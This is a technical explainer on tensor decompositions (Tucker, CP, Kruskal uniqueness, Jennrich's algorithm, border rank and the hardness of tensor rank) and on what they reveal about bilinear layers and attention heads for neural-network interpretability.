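Rotating the axes rarely makes the core sparse. With ten directions per index, a symmetrised core has 550 distinct entries, but rotations of the input and output axes have only 90 adjustable angles. For a typical tensor, these rotations can therefore set at most 90 entries to zero.

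Choosing particular axes requires an extra condition. HOSVD makes the slices of the core perpendicular to one another as arrays and orders them by size. This fixes the axes up to sign if the singular values along an index all differ. However, HOSVD chooses axes by how much squared weight they carry, so they may not be meaningful. They also have the same weaknesses as the eigenvectors of an interaction matrix, because they are perpendicular by construction and depend on how the input is scaled.

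Sparsity, meaning a core with as few nonzero entries as possible, is a better criterion for choosing axes. If a layer combines only a few pairs of features, there is reason to prefer the axes that reveal those pairs. But this is an assumption about the network, and sparsity doesn't always single out one set of axes. In the example, the cores for the product and the difference of squares each have two nonzero entries.

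LeSTD, a compression method that Tarasov and colleagues review, also produces a sparse core, but by deleting entries with low importance scores to save memory. On the language model GPT-J, perplexity rose by 0.7% at a compression ratio of 1.25 and by 459% at 2.5. Truncating the subspaces also contributed to these increases, so the result doesn't show how sparse the core could be with a better choice of axes.

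The strictest form of sparsity allows nonzero core entries only where all three indices are equal. This turns Tucker decomposition into CP decomposition, which is unique under mild conditions.

### A single SVD on MNIST

The procedure that Pearce and colleagues call higher-order SVD is simpler than the standard one. They unfold $B$ only along the output index and take one SVD:

$$B_{kij} = \sum_a \sigma_a\, u^{(a)}_k\, q^{(a)}_{ij} .$$

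Each $u^{(a)}$ is an output direction, and each $q^{(a)}$ is a symmetric matrix that is then decomposed into eigenvectors. The output directions apply to the whole layer, but each $q^{(a)}$ has its own eigenvectors, so there is no shared input subspace and no small core. The advantage is that, by the Eckart–Young theorem, truncating to $k$ output directions gives the smallest error possible for any choice of $k$ directions.

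Tarasov and colleagues warn that this route involves the full tensor, but we can find the output directions without building it. They are the eigenvectors of the $d \times d$ matrix $DKD^\top$, where

$$K_{hh'} = \tfrac12\big[(l_h \cdot l_{h'})(r_h \cdot r_{h'}) + (l_h \cdot r_{h'})(r_h \cdot l_{h'})\big]$$

and $l_h$ and $r_h$ are the rows of $L$ and $R$ for hidden unit $h$. For a bilinear version of LLaMA-3-8B, $K$ would have about 206 million entries, far fewer than $B$. Each $\sigma_a q^{(a)}$ is then the interaction matrix of $u^{(a)}$, which comes directly from the weights.

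Pearce and colleagues applied the procedure to their MNIST classifier. The most important output direction separated 1, 4 and 7, which have a prominent vertical line, from digits with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. The next direction also separated digits by vertical and horizontal strokes, but mostly those in the top half of the image. Some directions largely reflected a single digit, such as 5 or 6. Less important directions often picked out parts of digits that seemed meaningful but were hard to describe.

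These directions are contrasts that nobody specified in advance, which the method is designed to find. Yet the researchers found the results no easier to interpret than those of a digit-by-digit analysis. They expect the method to become more useful, but also to require more computation, as the number of output classes grows. MNIST is a weak test of this expectation because its ten labelled outputs already form a short, meaningful list.

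### Stacking attention heads

Attention layers also yield third-order tensors. Before the softmax, each head scores pairs of tokens with one $d \times d$ matrix, the product of its query and key matrices. *Tucker Attention* (Klein, Kusch and colleagues, 2026) stacks these matrices for all heads of a layer into a tensor with head, query and key indices. It stacks the products of the value and output matrices into another tensor.

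Several common attention designs limit the multilinear rank of these tensors. Grouped-query attention makes several heads share the same keys and values, which shrinks the key subspace. In the extreme case, multi-query attention, all heads share one set. Dborin's *Tensor Network Attention* obtains multi-query attention from the stacked tensor by grouping the head and query indices and taking an SVD against the key index, much like the single SVD on MNIST. Multi-head latent attention passes keys and values through one small shared vector, and can also do this for queries.

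Tucker Attention trains the core and factor matrices directly, so it can also limit the rank along the head index. Each head's matrix is then a weighted sum of a few matrices that all heads share. The table shows the rank limits for the tensor of scores and results for GPT-2 models that Klein and colleagues trained from scratch. Loss measures prediction error on held-out text, so lower is better.

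| Attention design | Rank limits (heads, queries, keys) | Attention parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12, 768, 768 | 28.3 million | 2.861 |
| Grouped-query, two key heads | 12, 768, 128 | 16.5 million | 2.869 |
| Multi-head latent | 12, 128, 128 | 13.0 million | 2.937 |
| Tucker | 8, 128, 128 | 7.9 million | 2.868 |
| Tucker | 8, 64, 64 | 3.1 million | 2.950 |

The rank limits follow from the architecture, so they don't show what a model learned. An analysis of the GPT-2 model with standard attention is more informative, because that model was free to use every direction. Klein and colleagues unfolded its tensors after training and found that the singular values declined at similar rates along all indices. This suggests that heads in an ordinary model overlap in the directions they read and in their matrices as a whole, so a list of separate heads overstates the number of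 independent parts.

There is less evidence for compressing the head index. Reducing its rank from 12 to 8 at the smallest size in the table saves only 11% of the parameters, so most of the savings come from the other subspaces. In a larger test with a billion-parameter model, the Tucker versions kept the head rank at 32, the full number of heads. One of them had a fifth of the grouped-query baseline's attention parameters and a loss of 2.65, compared with the baseline's 2.61. Each setup in that test had a single training run.

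Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text. This makes a head's scoring matrix change with the distance between two tokens, so the stacked tensor no longer determines the scores. Klein and colleagues move the rotation into the shared key subspace, which makes it compatible with their method but changes the architecture. With rotary embeddings, the larger Tucker model in the table had a loss of 2.881, and standard attention had 2.831.

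Other Tucker methods for attention aim to compress the model or improve its task performance rather than explain it. *TensorLLM* (2025) stacks each head's query, key, value and output matrices without multiplying them first, and uses the same factor matrices for all heads. According to Tarasov and colleagues, it compressed the attention weights of LLaMA-2-7B by a factor of 3.5 to 5.8, while the average score on four benchmarks rose by 7%.

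That is a striking result for compression, but the stacked tensor is poorly suited to interpretation because it depends on arbitrary choices. If we multiply a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and compensate in its key matrix, the attention scores stay the same, but the stacked tensor and the error from truncating it change. Multiplying the query and key matrices first, as in Tucker Attention, removes this ambiguity.

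A small error in the weights doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Tarasov and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that the closest approximation of a given size can be a poor replacement for the original tensor in a working model. In their survey, they classify nearly all Tucker methods for language models under adaptation, compression or inference. Of the seven areas they cover, interpretability is the least developed except for tokenization, for which they found no published tensor methods.

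## CP decomposition and when it is unique

Tucker decomposition finds subspaces but no particular axes within them. CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition often does single out individual directions, because it allows nothing but a sum of outer products:

$$T = \sum_{h=1}^{n} a_h \otimes b_h \otimes c_h, \qquad T_{kij} = \sum_{h=1}^{n} (a_h)_k\, (b_h)_i\, (c_h)_j .$$

The rank of $T$ is the smallest $n$ for which such a sum exists, just as for matrices. Older papers call the method CANDECOMP or PARAFAC.

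### Hidden units as terms

A bilinear layer comes with a CP decomposition already made. Let $l_h$ and $r_h$ be row $h$ of $L$ and $R$, and let $o_h$ be column $h$ of $D$, the direction in which hidden unit $h$ writes its output. The formula $B_{kij} = \sum_h D_{kh} L_{hi} R_{hj}$ then reads

$$B = \sum_{h=1}^{r} o_h \otimes l_h \otimes r_h ,$$

with one term per hidden unit, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out. The rank of $B$ is therefore the smallest number of hidden units that could produce the same unsymmetrised tensor.

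Computing the same function may take fewer units than the rank of the raw tensor. Suppose one unit computes $x_1 \cdot x_2$, another computes $x_2 \cdot x_1$, and the output adds them. The raw tensor has the single slice $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, which has rank 2, but one unit is enough to compute $2x_1x_2$.

### Why a second output removes the freedom to rotate

A matrix with equal eigenvalues, such as the identity, leaves us free to rotate its eigenvectors. A tensor can rule this out. With $e_1$ and $e_2$ as the unit vectors along the axes, take

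$$T = e_1 \otimes e_1 \otimes e_1 + e_2 \otimes e_2 \otimes e_2 ,$$

which belongs to the layer $y_1 = x_1^2$, $y_2 = x_2^2$. Contracting it with an output direction $u$ gives the diagonal matrix with entries $u_1$ and $u_2$.

Suppose the tensor is also the sum of another pair of terms, with output vectors $a$ and $a'$. If we contract with a nonzero $u$ perpendicular to $a'$, the second term vanishes, leaving a matrix of rank at most 1. But the diagonal matrix has rank 2 unless $u$ lies along an axis, so $a'$ must lie along an axis too. The same argument applies to $a$. The matrix left in each case is a multiple of $e_1e_1^\top$ or $e_2e_2^\top$, so the two original terms are the only possible ones.

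Rotating the two squares would preserve the sum of the outputs, but not each output separately.

A CP decomposition counts as unique if we can change it in only two trivial ways. We can reorder its terms, and we can rescale the vectors within a term as long as the three scaling factors multiply to 1. *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2013) allows both changes in its definition of uniqueness. In a bilinear layer, they correspond to reordering the hidden units and, for example, doubling one of a hidden unit's weight rows while halving another.

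### Kruskal's theorem

Joseph Kruskal's 1977 theorem gives a condition under which a CP decomposition is unique. The condition uses k-rank, a stricter version of matrix rank. The k-rank of a matrix is the largest number $k$ such that every set of $k$ columns is linearly independent, whereas ordinary rank needs only one such set. For example, the matrix with columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(2,0)$ has rank 2 but k-rank 1, because the first and third columns are parallel.

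The CP decomposition is not unique when two hidden units have parallel output vectors. Together, the two units contribute the matrix $l_1r_1^\top + l_2r_2^\top$, up to scale, in a single output direction, and we can write this matrix as a sum of two rank-one terms in infinitely many ways.

Write $k_D$ for the k-rank of $D$, and $k_L$ and $k_R$ for the k-ranks of $L^\top$ and $R^\top$, whose columns are the units' weight rows. If

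$$k_D + k_L + k_R \ge 2r + 2,$$

then $B$ has rank exactly $r$ and its decomposition into $r$ terms is unique. The two-input layer used in earlier sections just qualifies, since all three k-ranks are 2 and $2r + 2 = 6$.

The TinyStories model of Pearce and colleagues has $d = 512$ and $r = 2048$. None of its k-ranks can exceed 512, so their sum is at most 1,536, while Kruskal's condition requires at least 4,098. With 512 inputs and outputs, the condition can hold only up to $r = 767$, whatever the weights are.

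### Results that reach further

Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a decomposition that fails it can still be unique. Stronger results exist for generic uniqueness, which means uniqueness with probability one when we draw all the weights at random from a continuous distribution.

*On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank* (Chiantini and Ottaviani, 2011) proves generic uniqueness for up to $d^2/4$ terms when all three indices have $d$ values and $d$ is a power of two. It also gives an upper limit on the number of terms by counting parameters. Each term has $3d - 2$ free parameters after discounting rescaling, and the tensor has $d^3$ entries, so infinitely many decompositions fit when there are more than $d^3/(3d - 2)$ terms.

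In *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL*, Domanov and De Lathauwer (2014) derive a new bound and list earlier ones. The table applies these results to $d = 512$.

| Result | Largest number of terms | For $d = 512$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kruskal's theorem | $(3d-2)/2$ | 767 |
| Domanov and De Lathauwer's bound | $2d - 1 - \sqrt d$ | 1,000 |
| Chiantini and Ottaviani's bound | $d^2/4$ | 65,536 |
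| Strongest earlier bound in Domanov and De Lathauwer's list | $d^3/(3d-2) - d$ | 86,983 |
| Limit from counting | $d^3/(3d-2)$ | 87,495 |

A random layer with 2,048 hidden units is therefore well within the range where the decomposition is unique. Counting parameters alone couldn't have proved this. For $4 \times 4 \times 4$ tensors, the count is consistent with uniqueness up to six terms, but Chiantini and Ottaviani prove that a typical complex tensor of rank 6 has exactly two decompositions.

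Generic uniqueness results make uniqueness plausible for a particular layer but don't prove it, because trained weights are not random draws. Kruskal's condition is also hard to check directly, since computing a k-rank can require testing every subset of columns, and there are more than $10^{490}$ ways to choose 512 hidden units from 2,048.

### Jennrich's algorithm

When there are no more hidden units than inputs, we can compute the decomposition with ordinary eigenvectors. This method is usually called Jennrich's algorithm or simultaneous diagonalisation. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) describes its central step, which compares two random mixtures of the tensor's slices.

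For two output directions $u$ and $w$, the interaction matrices are $M_u = L^\top \operatorname{diag}(D^\top u) R$ and $M_w = L^\top \operatorname{diag}(D^\top w) R$. If $r = d$ and everything is invertible, $R$ cancels in the product

$$M_u M_w^{-1} = L^\top \operatorname{diag}\!\left(\frac{o_h \cdot u}{o_h \cdot w}\right) (L^\top)^{-1} .$$

This is an eigendecomposition whose eigenvectors are the rows of $L$. The steps are:

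1. Choose $u$ and $w$ at random and compute $M_u$ and $M_w$ from the tensor.
2. Find the eigenvectors of $M_u M_w^{-1}$, which are the rows of $L$ up to scale.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $M_u^\top (M_w^\top)^{-1}$, which are the rows of $R$ up to scale.
4. Pair each row of $L$ with the row of $R$ that has the same eigenvalue.
5. Solve a system of linear equations for $D$.

We can test it on the raw tensor of the two-input layer, pretending not to know the weights:

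$$B_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ -5 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To keep the numbers simple, let $u$ and $w$ be the two output axes, so that $M_u = B_1$ and $M_w = B_2$. Then

$$B_1 B_2^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.7 & -0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_1^\top (B_2^\top)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have eigenvalues 0.5 and $-1$. For 0.5, the eigenvectors are $(1,-2)$ and $(1,1)$, and for $-1$ they are $(2,1)$ and $(1,0)$. These pairs are the rows of $L$ and $R$. Step 5 looks for numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with

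$$B_1 = \alpha \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} + \beta \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which gives $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the first row of $D$. The same equation for $B_2$ gives the second row, $(2, -1)$. The algorithm has recovered the whole layer, including two rows of $R$ that aren't perpendicular. No eigendecomposition of a single symmetric matrix could have returned them.

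The rows of $L$ must be linearly independent, and so must the rows of $R$. No two columns of $D$ may be parallel, because the corresponding eigenvalues would coincide. Independent rows require $r \le d$, since a $512 \times 512$ matrix can't have 2,048 independent eigenvectors. Domanov and De Lathauwer relax some of the requirements, but every generic condition in their summary still needs one index with about as many values as there are terms. So we know that a random layer of this size has a unique decomposition, but we don't have an eigenvector method that would find it.

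### The function fixes less than the raw tensor

Kruskal's theorem implies that the recovered layer's raw tensor has a unique decomposition. But the function determines only the symmetrised tensor, so layers with different raw tensors can compute the same function. An earlier section gave an example, a second two-unit layer that computes the same function as the recovered layer but has a different raw tensor and quite different hidden units.

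Symmetrising turns each hidden unit into an output vector times a symmetric matrix of rank at most two:

$$B^{\text{sym}} = \sum_{h=1}^{r} o_h \otimes S_h, \qquad S_h = \tfrac12\,(l_h r_h^\top + r_h l_h^\top).$$

One option is to split every $S_h$ further, into squares, to obtain a CP decomposition with terms $o \otimes v \otimes v$. Domanov and De Lathauwer study this partially symmetric form, which psychometricians call INDSCAL. For a bilinear layer it is too fine. The two squares that come from one hidden unit share an output vector, and parallel output vectors destroy uniqueness. For example, the squares of $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ are not the only ones that give $x_1x_2$:

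$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14\big(2x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2\big)^2 - \tfrac14\big(2x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2\big)^2 .$$

It makes more sense to leave $S_h$ whole, which gives a block-term decomposition, a sum of terms that are each a vector times a matrix of limited rank. According to *On partial and generic uniqueness of block term tensor decompositions* (2013), such decompositions are often unique when CP decompositions aren't. If the blocks are unique, so are the hidden units, because a quadratic polynomial factors into linear functions in only one way. Any other layer with $r$ units and the same function then differs only by reordering units, rescaling them, or swapping a row of $L$ with the matching row of $R$.

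The two-input layer fails this test because every $2 \times 2$ matrix has rank at most two, so the limit on rank rules out nothing. With four inputs it starts to matter. Take the layer

$$y_1 = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4, \qquad y_2 = x_1x_2 - x_3x_4 .$$

The first output alone is ambiguous, since it also equals $\tfrac12(x_1+x_3)(x_2+x_4) + \tfrac12(x_1-x_3)(x_2-x_4)$. But a mixture $u_1y_1 + u_2y_2$ has an interaction matrix of rank 4 unless $u_1 = \pm u_2$, in which case only one of the products $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ remains. By the argument used for the two squares, these two products are the only units that work. Jennrich's algorithm also finds them, since $M_1M_2^{-1}$ is diagonal with entries $1, 1, -1, -1$, and the repeated eigenvalues group $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$.

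### How many hidden units the function can determine

Domanov and De Lathauwer quote a theorem for this block version of the algorithm. If all $2r$ rows of $L$ and $R$ are linearly independent and no two columns of $D$ are parallel, the blocks are unique and we can compute them from eigenvectors. For $d = 512$, this allows up to 256 hidden units. A Kruskal-type condition in the same paper raises the limit to 510 for typical weights if the columns of $D$ are linearly independent.

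*Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties* (Blomenhofer and Casarotti, 2023) proves a much more general theorem about sums of blocks from a family that stays the same under changes of coordinates, such as all products of linear functions. If each block has $N$ free parameters and the blocks lie in a space of dimension $S$, then the decomposition of a sum of up to about $S/N - N$ blocks is generically unique, under a mild extra condition.

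Their paper doesn't discuss neural networks, but hidden units satisfy its assumptions. A unit with 512 inputs and outputs has $N = 1534$ free parameters. The symmetrised tensor has 512 slices with 131,328 free entries each, so $S$ is about 67.2 million. The theorem gives uniqueness for up to roughly 42,000 hidden units. At 2,048 units, the function of a typical layer therefore determines its hidden units, apart from order, scale and swaps.

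This is less surprising given the sizes involved. The layer's three weight matrices contain 3.1 million numbers, while its tensor has 67 million free entries, so there are over 20 times as many equations as unknowns. The layer also cannot represent most quadratic functions. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the $L$, $R$ form is less expressive than a full bilinear map. By Blomenhofer and Casarotti's bounds, a typical symmetrised tensor of this size with complex entries would need about 44,000 to 45,000 hidden units.

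### Spare units and stacked layers

One superfluous hidden unit is enough to destroy uniqueness. For any vector $s$,

$$(l \cdot x)(r \cdot x) = (l \cdot x)(s \cdot x) + (l \cdot x)\big((r - s) \cdot x\big),$$

so two units can share the work of one in infinitely many ways. A unit with zero output weights is also superfluous, and its rows of $L$ and $R$ can then be anything. A trained layer with such units falls outside the generic case.

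*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for networks whose hidden units each raise a single linear function to a power. It builds on work by Kileel, Trager and Bruna that connected such networks to tensor decompositions. Squaring units are bilinear units with $l_h = r_h$, so the partially symmetric CP decomposition describes them exactly. With 512 inputs and outputs, the paper's Kruskal-type condition again allows up to 767 squaring units.

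The main theorem of Usevich and colleagues extends uniqueness to deep networks. They divide a network into overlapping blocks, each with two weight matrices and the powers between them. If every block is identifiable on its own, sometimes with a reduced number of inputs, then only finitely many essentially different sets of weights produce a typical network's function. They conjecture that there is only one such set.

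Particular networks can still be exceptions. Consider the outputs $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)^2$ and $(x_1^2 - x_2^2)^2$. One network first computes $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, takes their sum and difference, and squares both. Another first computes $(x_1 + x_2)^2$ and $(x_1 - x_2)^2$. Half their sum is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and half their difference is $2x_1x_2$. Squaring these and subtracting gives the second output, because

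$$(x_1^2 - x_2^2)^2 = (x_1^2 + x_2^2)^2 - (2x_1x_2)^2 .$$

Each block is unique by itself in both networks, yet someone who reads the first layer would report different features in each.

### Eigenvectors as a longer CP decomposition

The eigenvectors from earlier sections also form a CP decomposition if we collect them for enough output directions. Pearce and colleagues take $m$ directions $u_1, \dots, u_m$ that span the output space and make them the columns of a matrix $U$. Let $p_a$ be the rows of its pseudo-inverse, which generalises the inverse to matrices that aren't square. Then

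$$B^{\text{sym}} = \sum_{a=1}^{m} p_a \otimes M_{u_a} = \sum_{a=1}^{m} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_{a,i}\; p_a \otimes v_{a,i} \otimes v_{a,i} ,$$

where $\lambda_{a,i}$ and $v_{a,i}$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the symmetrised $M_{u_a}$. The pseudo-inverse prevents similar output directions from counting twice.

For the two-input layer and its two output axes, this gives

$$y_1 = 3x_1^2 - 2x_2^2, \qquad y_2 = 0.05\,(3x_1 - x_2)^2 - 0.45\,(x_1 + 3x_2)^2 ,$$

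four terms for a layer with two hidden units. In a layer with 512 inputs and outputs there are up to 262,144 terms, although splitting each of its 2,048 hidden units into two squares would need only 4,096. With the 2,048 features of a sparse autoencoder as output directions, the number rises to about a million.

This decomposition has far more terms than the minimum, so the uniqueness theorems don't apply, and a different $U$ gives different terms. It still has the advantage of ranking the terms for each output, whereas all 2,048 hidden units may contribute to a single output.

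### What uniqueness says about meaning

In signal processing, a unique decomposition can separate mixed signals into their real sources, and Domanov and De Lathauwer describe this use, where each term corresponds to one source. The terms can be read this way because the sources are already known to mix in a way that gives each one a single outer product. Uniqueness alone would not justify that reading. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect one outer product per concept in a neural network.

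Uniqueness makes CP decomposition less informative for a bilinear layer. If the decomposition of $B$ into $r$ terms is unique, computing it returns the rows of $L$ and $R$ and the columns of $D$, which we already had. Whether these are meaningful depends on whether individual neurons are, and the research described earlier is divided on that. When a concept depends on many hidden units, uniqueness also means that no other set of $r$ units could concentrate it in a single unit while computing the same function.

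Adding angles is a simple case of a concept that needs several units. If the inputs are $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$ and $(\cos\beta, \sin\beta)$, the layer

$$y_1 = x_1x_3 - x_2x_4, \qquad y_2 = x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$$

outputs the cosine and sine of $\alpha + \beta$. Two hidden units can't compute both outputs, because every mixture of them has an interaction matrix of rank 4. Three can, for example $x_3(x_1 + x_2)$, $x_1(x_4 - x_3)$ and $x_2(x_3 + x_4)$. None of these products means anything in terms of angles. They aren't unique either, since we can rotate the first pair of inputs by any angle and the second pair by the opposite angle, which changes the units but not the outputs.

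Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single bilinear layer to add numbers modulo 113, a task that networks are known to solve by representing numbers as angles. A layer that contains an exact angle-adding part belongs to the measure-zero set that generic uniqueness theorems do not cover. Training can lead to such exceptions because useful functions often have symmetries.

An exact decomposition can also be unique only because of a negligible part of the layer's output. If the second output in the four-input example becomes $y_2 = 0.001\,(x_1x_2 - x_3x_4)$, the two units are still unique. But the rotated pair, $(x_1+x_3)(x_2+x_4)$ and $(x_1-x_3)(x_2-x_4)$, reproduces $y_1$ exactly and misses only the tiny $y_2$. If the rest of the network uses only $y_1$, the dot product of $(x_1, x_3)$ and $(x_2, x_4)$, both pairs describe what the layer computes equally well.

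One remedy is to use larger blocks. Domanov and De Lathauwer stress that components can be unique without having rank 1, so one block could hold everything that a dot product or an angle addition contributes to one output direction. Another is to allow more terms than hidden units and prefer sparse ones, similar to the dictionary learning that Pearce and colleagues suggest. A third is to look for an approximation with fewer terms than the layer has hidden units. This could reveal structure that is hard to see in the individual units, but finding the fewest terms is NP-hard in general, and a best approximation of a given rank may not exist.

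## Why tensor rank is hard to compute

There are two separate obstacles to finding a shorter CP decomposition. A best approximation with fewer terms may not exist, even for a tensor with only eight entries. Finding the rank is also NP-hard, which describes how the work grows with the tensor's size.

### Approximations that never settle

Take two perpendicular vectors $a$ and $b$ of length one, and write $a^{\otimes 3}$ for $a \otimes a \otimes a$. For any number $n$, the tensor

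$$A_n = n\left(a + \tfrac1n b\right)^{\otimes 3} - n\,a^{\otimes 3}$$

is a sum of two outer products. When we multiply it out, the large multiples of $a^{\otimes 3}$ cancel:

$$A_n = \underbrace{a \otimes a \otimes b + a \otimes b \otimes a + b \otimes a \otimes a}_{A} \;+\; \tfrac1n\,(a \otimes b \otimes b + b \otimes a \otimes b + b \otimes b \otimes a) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{n^2}\, b^{\otimes 3} .$$

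As $n$ grows, $A_n$ comes as close to $A$ as we like. But $A$ has rank 3. To see why, let $a$ and $b$ be the coordinate axes, so that $A$ belongs to the layer $y_1 = 2x_1x_2$, $y_2 = x_1^2$. Contracting $A$ with an output direction $u$ gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} u_2 & u_1 \\ u_1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 2 unless $u_1 = 0$. If two terms were enough, a direction $u$ perpendicular to one term's output vector would leave a matrix of rank at most 1. Both output vectors would then have to lie along the first axis, and the second output would always be zero.

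The two terms of $A_n$ are squaring units, and the first output they compute is $n(x_1 + x_2/n)^2 - nx_1^2$. This is a difference quotient, which tends to a derivative of the square as $n$ grows. At $x = (3,1)$ with $n = 100$ it equals $906.01 - 900 = 6.01$, while the exact output is 6.

Ordinary hidden units can compute this layer exactly with the two products $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_1$. With four inputs, though, they have the same problem. Consider

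$$y_1 = x_1x_4 + x_2x_3, \qquad y_2 = x_1x_2 .$$

Any mixture of the outputs that includes $y_1$ has an interaction matrix of rank 4, so two hidden units can't compute both outputs exactly. But two units can approximate both arbitrarily closely as $n$ grows. The first unit computes $(x_1 + x_3/n)(x_2 + x_4/n)$ with output weights $(n, 1)$, and the second computes $x_1x_2$ with output weights $(-n, 0)$.

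The border rank of a tensor is the smallest number of terms whose sum can approximate it to any accuracy. For a matrix, border rank always equals rank, but the tensor $A$ has rank 3 and border rank 2. De Silva and Lim write in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* that Bini, Capovani, Lotti and Romani published the first explicit example of such a difference in 1979, a sequence of rank-5 tensors that converges to one of rank 6. De Silva and Lim prove that a limit of rank-2 tensors of order three has rank at most 3, but that the increase in rank can be arbitrarily large for sequences of higher-rank tensors.

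De Silva and Lim show that, for every size from $2 \times 2 \times 2$ upwards, the third-order tensors without a best rank-2 approximation fill a region of positive volume, so a randomly drawn tensor has a nonzero chance of being one of them. Changing how we measure distance doesn't prevent this.

The angle-adding layer from the previous section lies in such a region. If we treat $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_3, x_4)$ as separate inputs, its tensor has the slices

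$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_1M_2^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $M_1M_2^{-1}$ are $\pm i$. If the tensor had only two terms, Jennrich's algorithm would find real eigenvalues, so the rank must be 3. Small changes to the weights leave the eigenvalues complex, so every nearby tensor also has rank 3. De Silva and Lim prove that no $2 \times 2 \times 2$ tensor of rank 3 has a best rank-2 approximation, so none of these tensors has one. The error of a two-term fit can approach zero for $A$, but for these tensors it can only approach a positive lower limit, which no fit attains.

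De Silva and Lim also note that every tensor has a best rank-1 approximation and, for any choice of subspace dimensions, a best Tucker approximation. The Tucker approximation exists because unfolding the tensor turns the limits on dimension into limits on matrix rank.

### What a fitting algorithm does

Alternating least squares is the usual way to fit a CP decomposition. It holds two of the three sets of vectors fixed, solves a linear least-squares problem for the third, and repeats this for each set in turn. When it fits two terms to $A$, it has no optimum to reach, because larger terms always allow a better fit. The table shows this trade-off between term size and fit for the tensors $A_n$. For comparison, the size of $A$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 1.73.

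| $n$ | Sizes of the two terms | Cosine similarity between them | Distance to $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 and 1.00 | −0.35 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 10.15 and 10.00 | −0.985 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 100.02 and 100.00 | −0.9999 | 0.017 |

De Silva and Lim prove that when tensors of low rank converge to one of higher rank, some terms in their decompositions must grow without bound. Psychometricians and chemometricians call this divergence degeneracy and have studied it.

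The result is misleading for interpretation. Both terms end up almost parallel to $a^{\otimes 3}$, with opposite signs, but $A$ has no component in that direction. A researcher who labelled the two terms would give both the same label, for a feature that $A$ doesn't contain.

Limiting the size of the terms guarantees that a best fit exists. If the terms stay bounded, any sequence of improving fits has a subsequence in which each term converges, so the limit has no more terms than the fits did. Orthogonal terms are always bounded because none can be larger than their sum, which is why the SVD of a matrix avoids the problem. Nonnegative terms are also bounded because they can't cancel, but they can't represent the weights of a bilinear layer, which have both signs.

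A penalty on large terms works too, but the terms we find then depend on the penalty's strength as well as on the tensor. Suppose we add $\mu$ times the sum of the squared term sizes to the squared error. For $A_n$, the total is about $3/n^2 + 2\mu n^2$, which is smallest at $n = (3/(2\mu))^{1/4}$. With $\mu = 0.00015$, the best $n$ is about 10, and with a penalty 10,000 times weaker it is about 100.

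### The hardness results

The rank of a tensor always exists, unlike a best approximation, but it is hard to find. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

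Håstad proved in 1990 that deciding whether a third-order tensor has rank at most $k$ is NP-complete over finite fields and NP-hard over the rational numbers. Hillar and Lim extended NP-hardness to the real and complex numbers in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* (2009).

They also showed that finding the best rank-1 approximation is NP-hard, even for symmetric tensors. For a bilinear layer, the best rank-1 approximation of the symmetrised tensor comes from the unit-length input that produces the longest output vector. When the output direction is fixed, the top eigenvector gives the input with the strongest response, but the problem is NP-hard when the output direction can vary.

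Deciding whether a tensor has rank at most $k$ over the real numbers is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is a stronger result than NP-hardness. This class of problems is called the existential theory of the reals. Tensor rank belongs to it because a tensor has rank at most $k$ exactly when a certain system of polynomial equations, one for each entry of the tensor, has a real solution. In the other direction, *The Complexity of Tensor Rank* (Schaefer and Štefankovič, 2016) shows how to convert any system of polynomial equations and inequalities, in polynomial time, into a tensor and a number $k$ such that the tensor has rank at most $k$ exactly when the system has a real solution.

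A tensor's rank can depend on which numbers are allowed, because the smallest exact decomposition may need irrational entries. For example, the outputs $x_1x_3 + 2x_2x_4$ and $x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$ need only two products if the weights may include $\sqrt2$, but three if all weights must be rational. *How hard is the tensor rank?* (Shitov, 2016) proves that no algorithm can determine the rank of every tensor over the integers. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) credits the same paper with showing that computing rank over the reals remains hard for symmetric tensors, as Hillar and Lim had conjectured.

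Approximating the rank is also hard, at least when the estimate must be very precise. Swernofsky proved in *Tensor Rank is Hard to Approximate* (2018) that estimating the rank within a factor just below $1 + 1/1852$ is NP-hard. For a tensor of rank 2,048, this means an error of about one hidden unit, so the theorem doesn't rule out fast algorithms that give a rough estimate.

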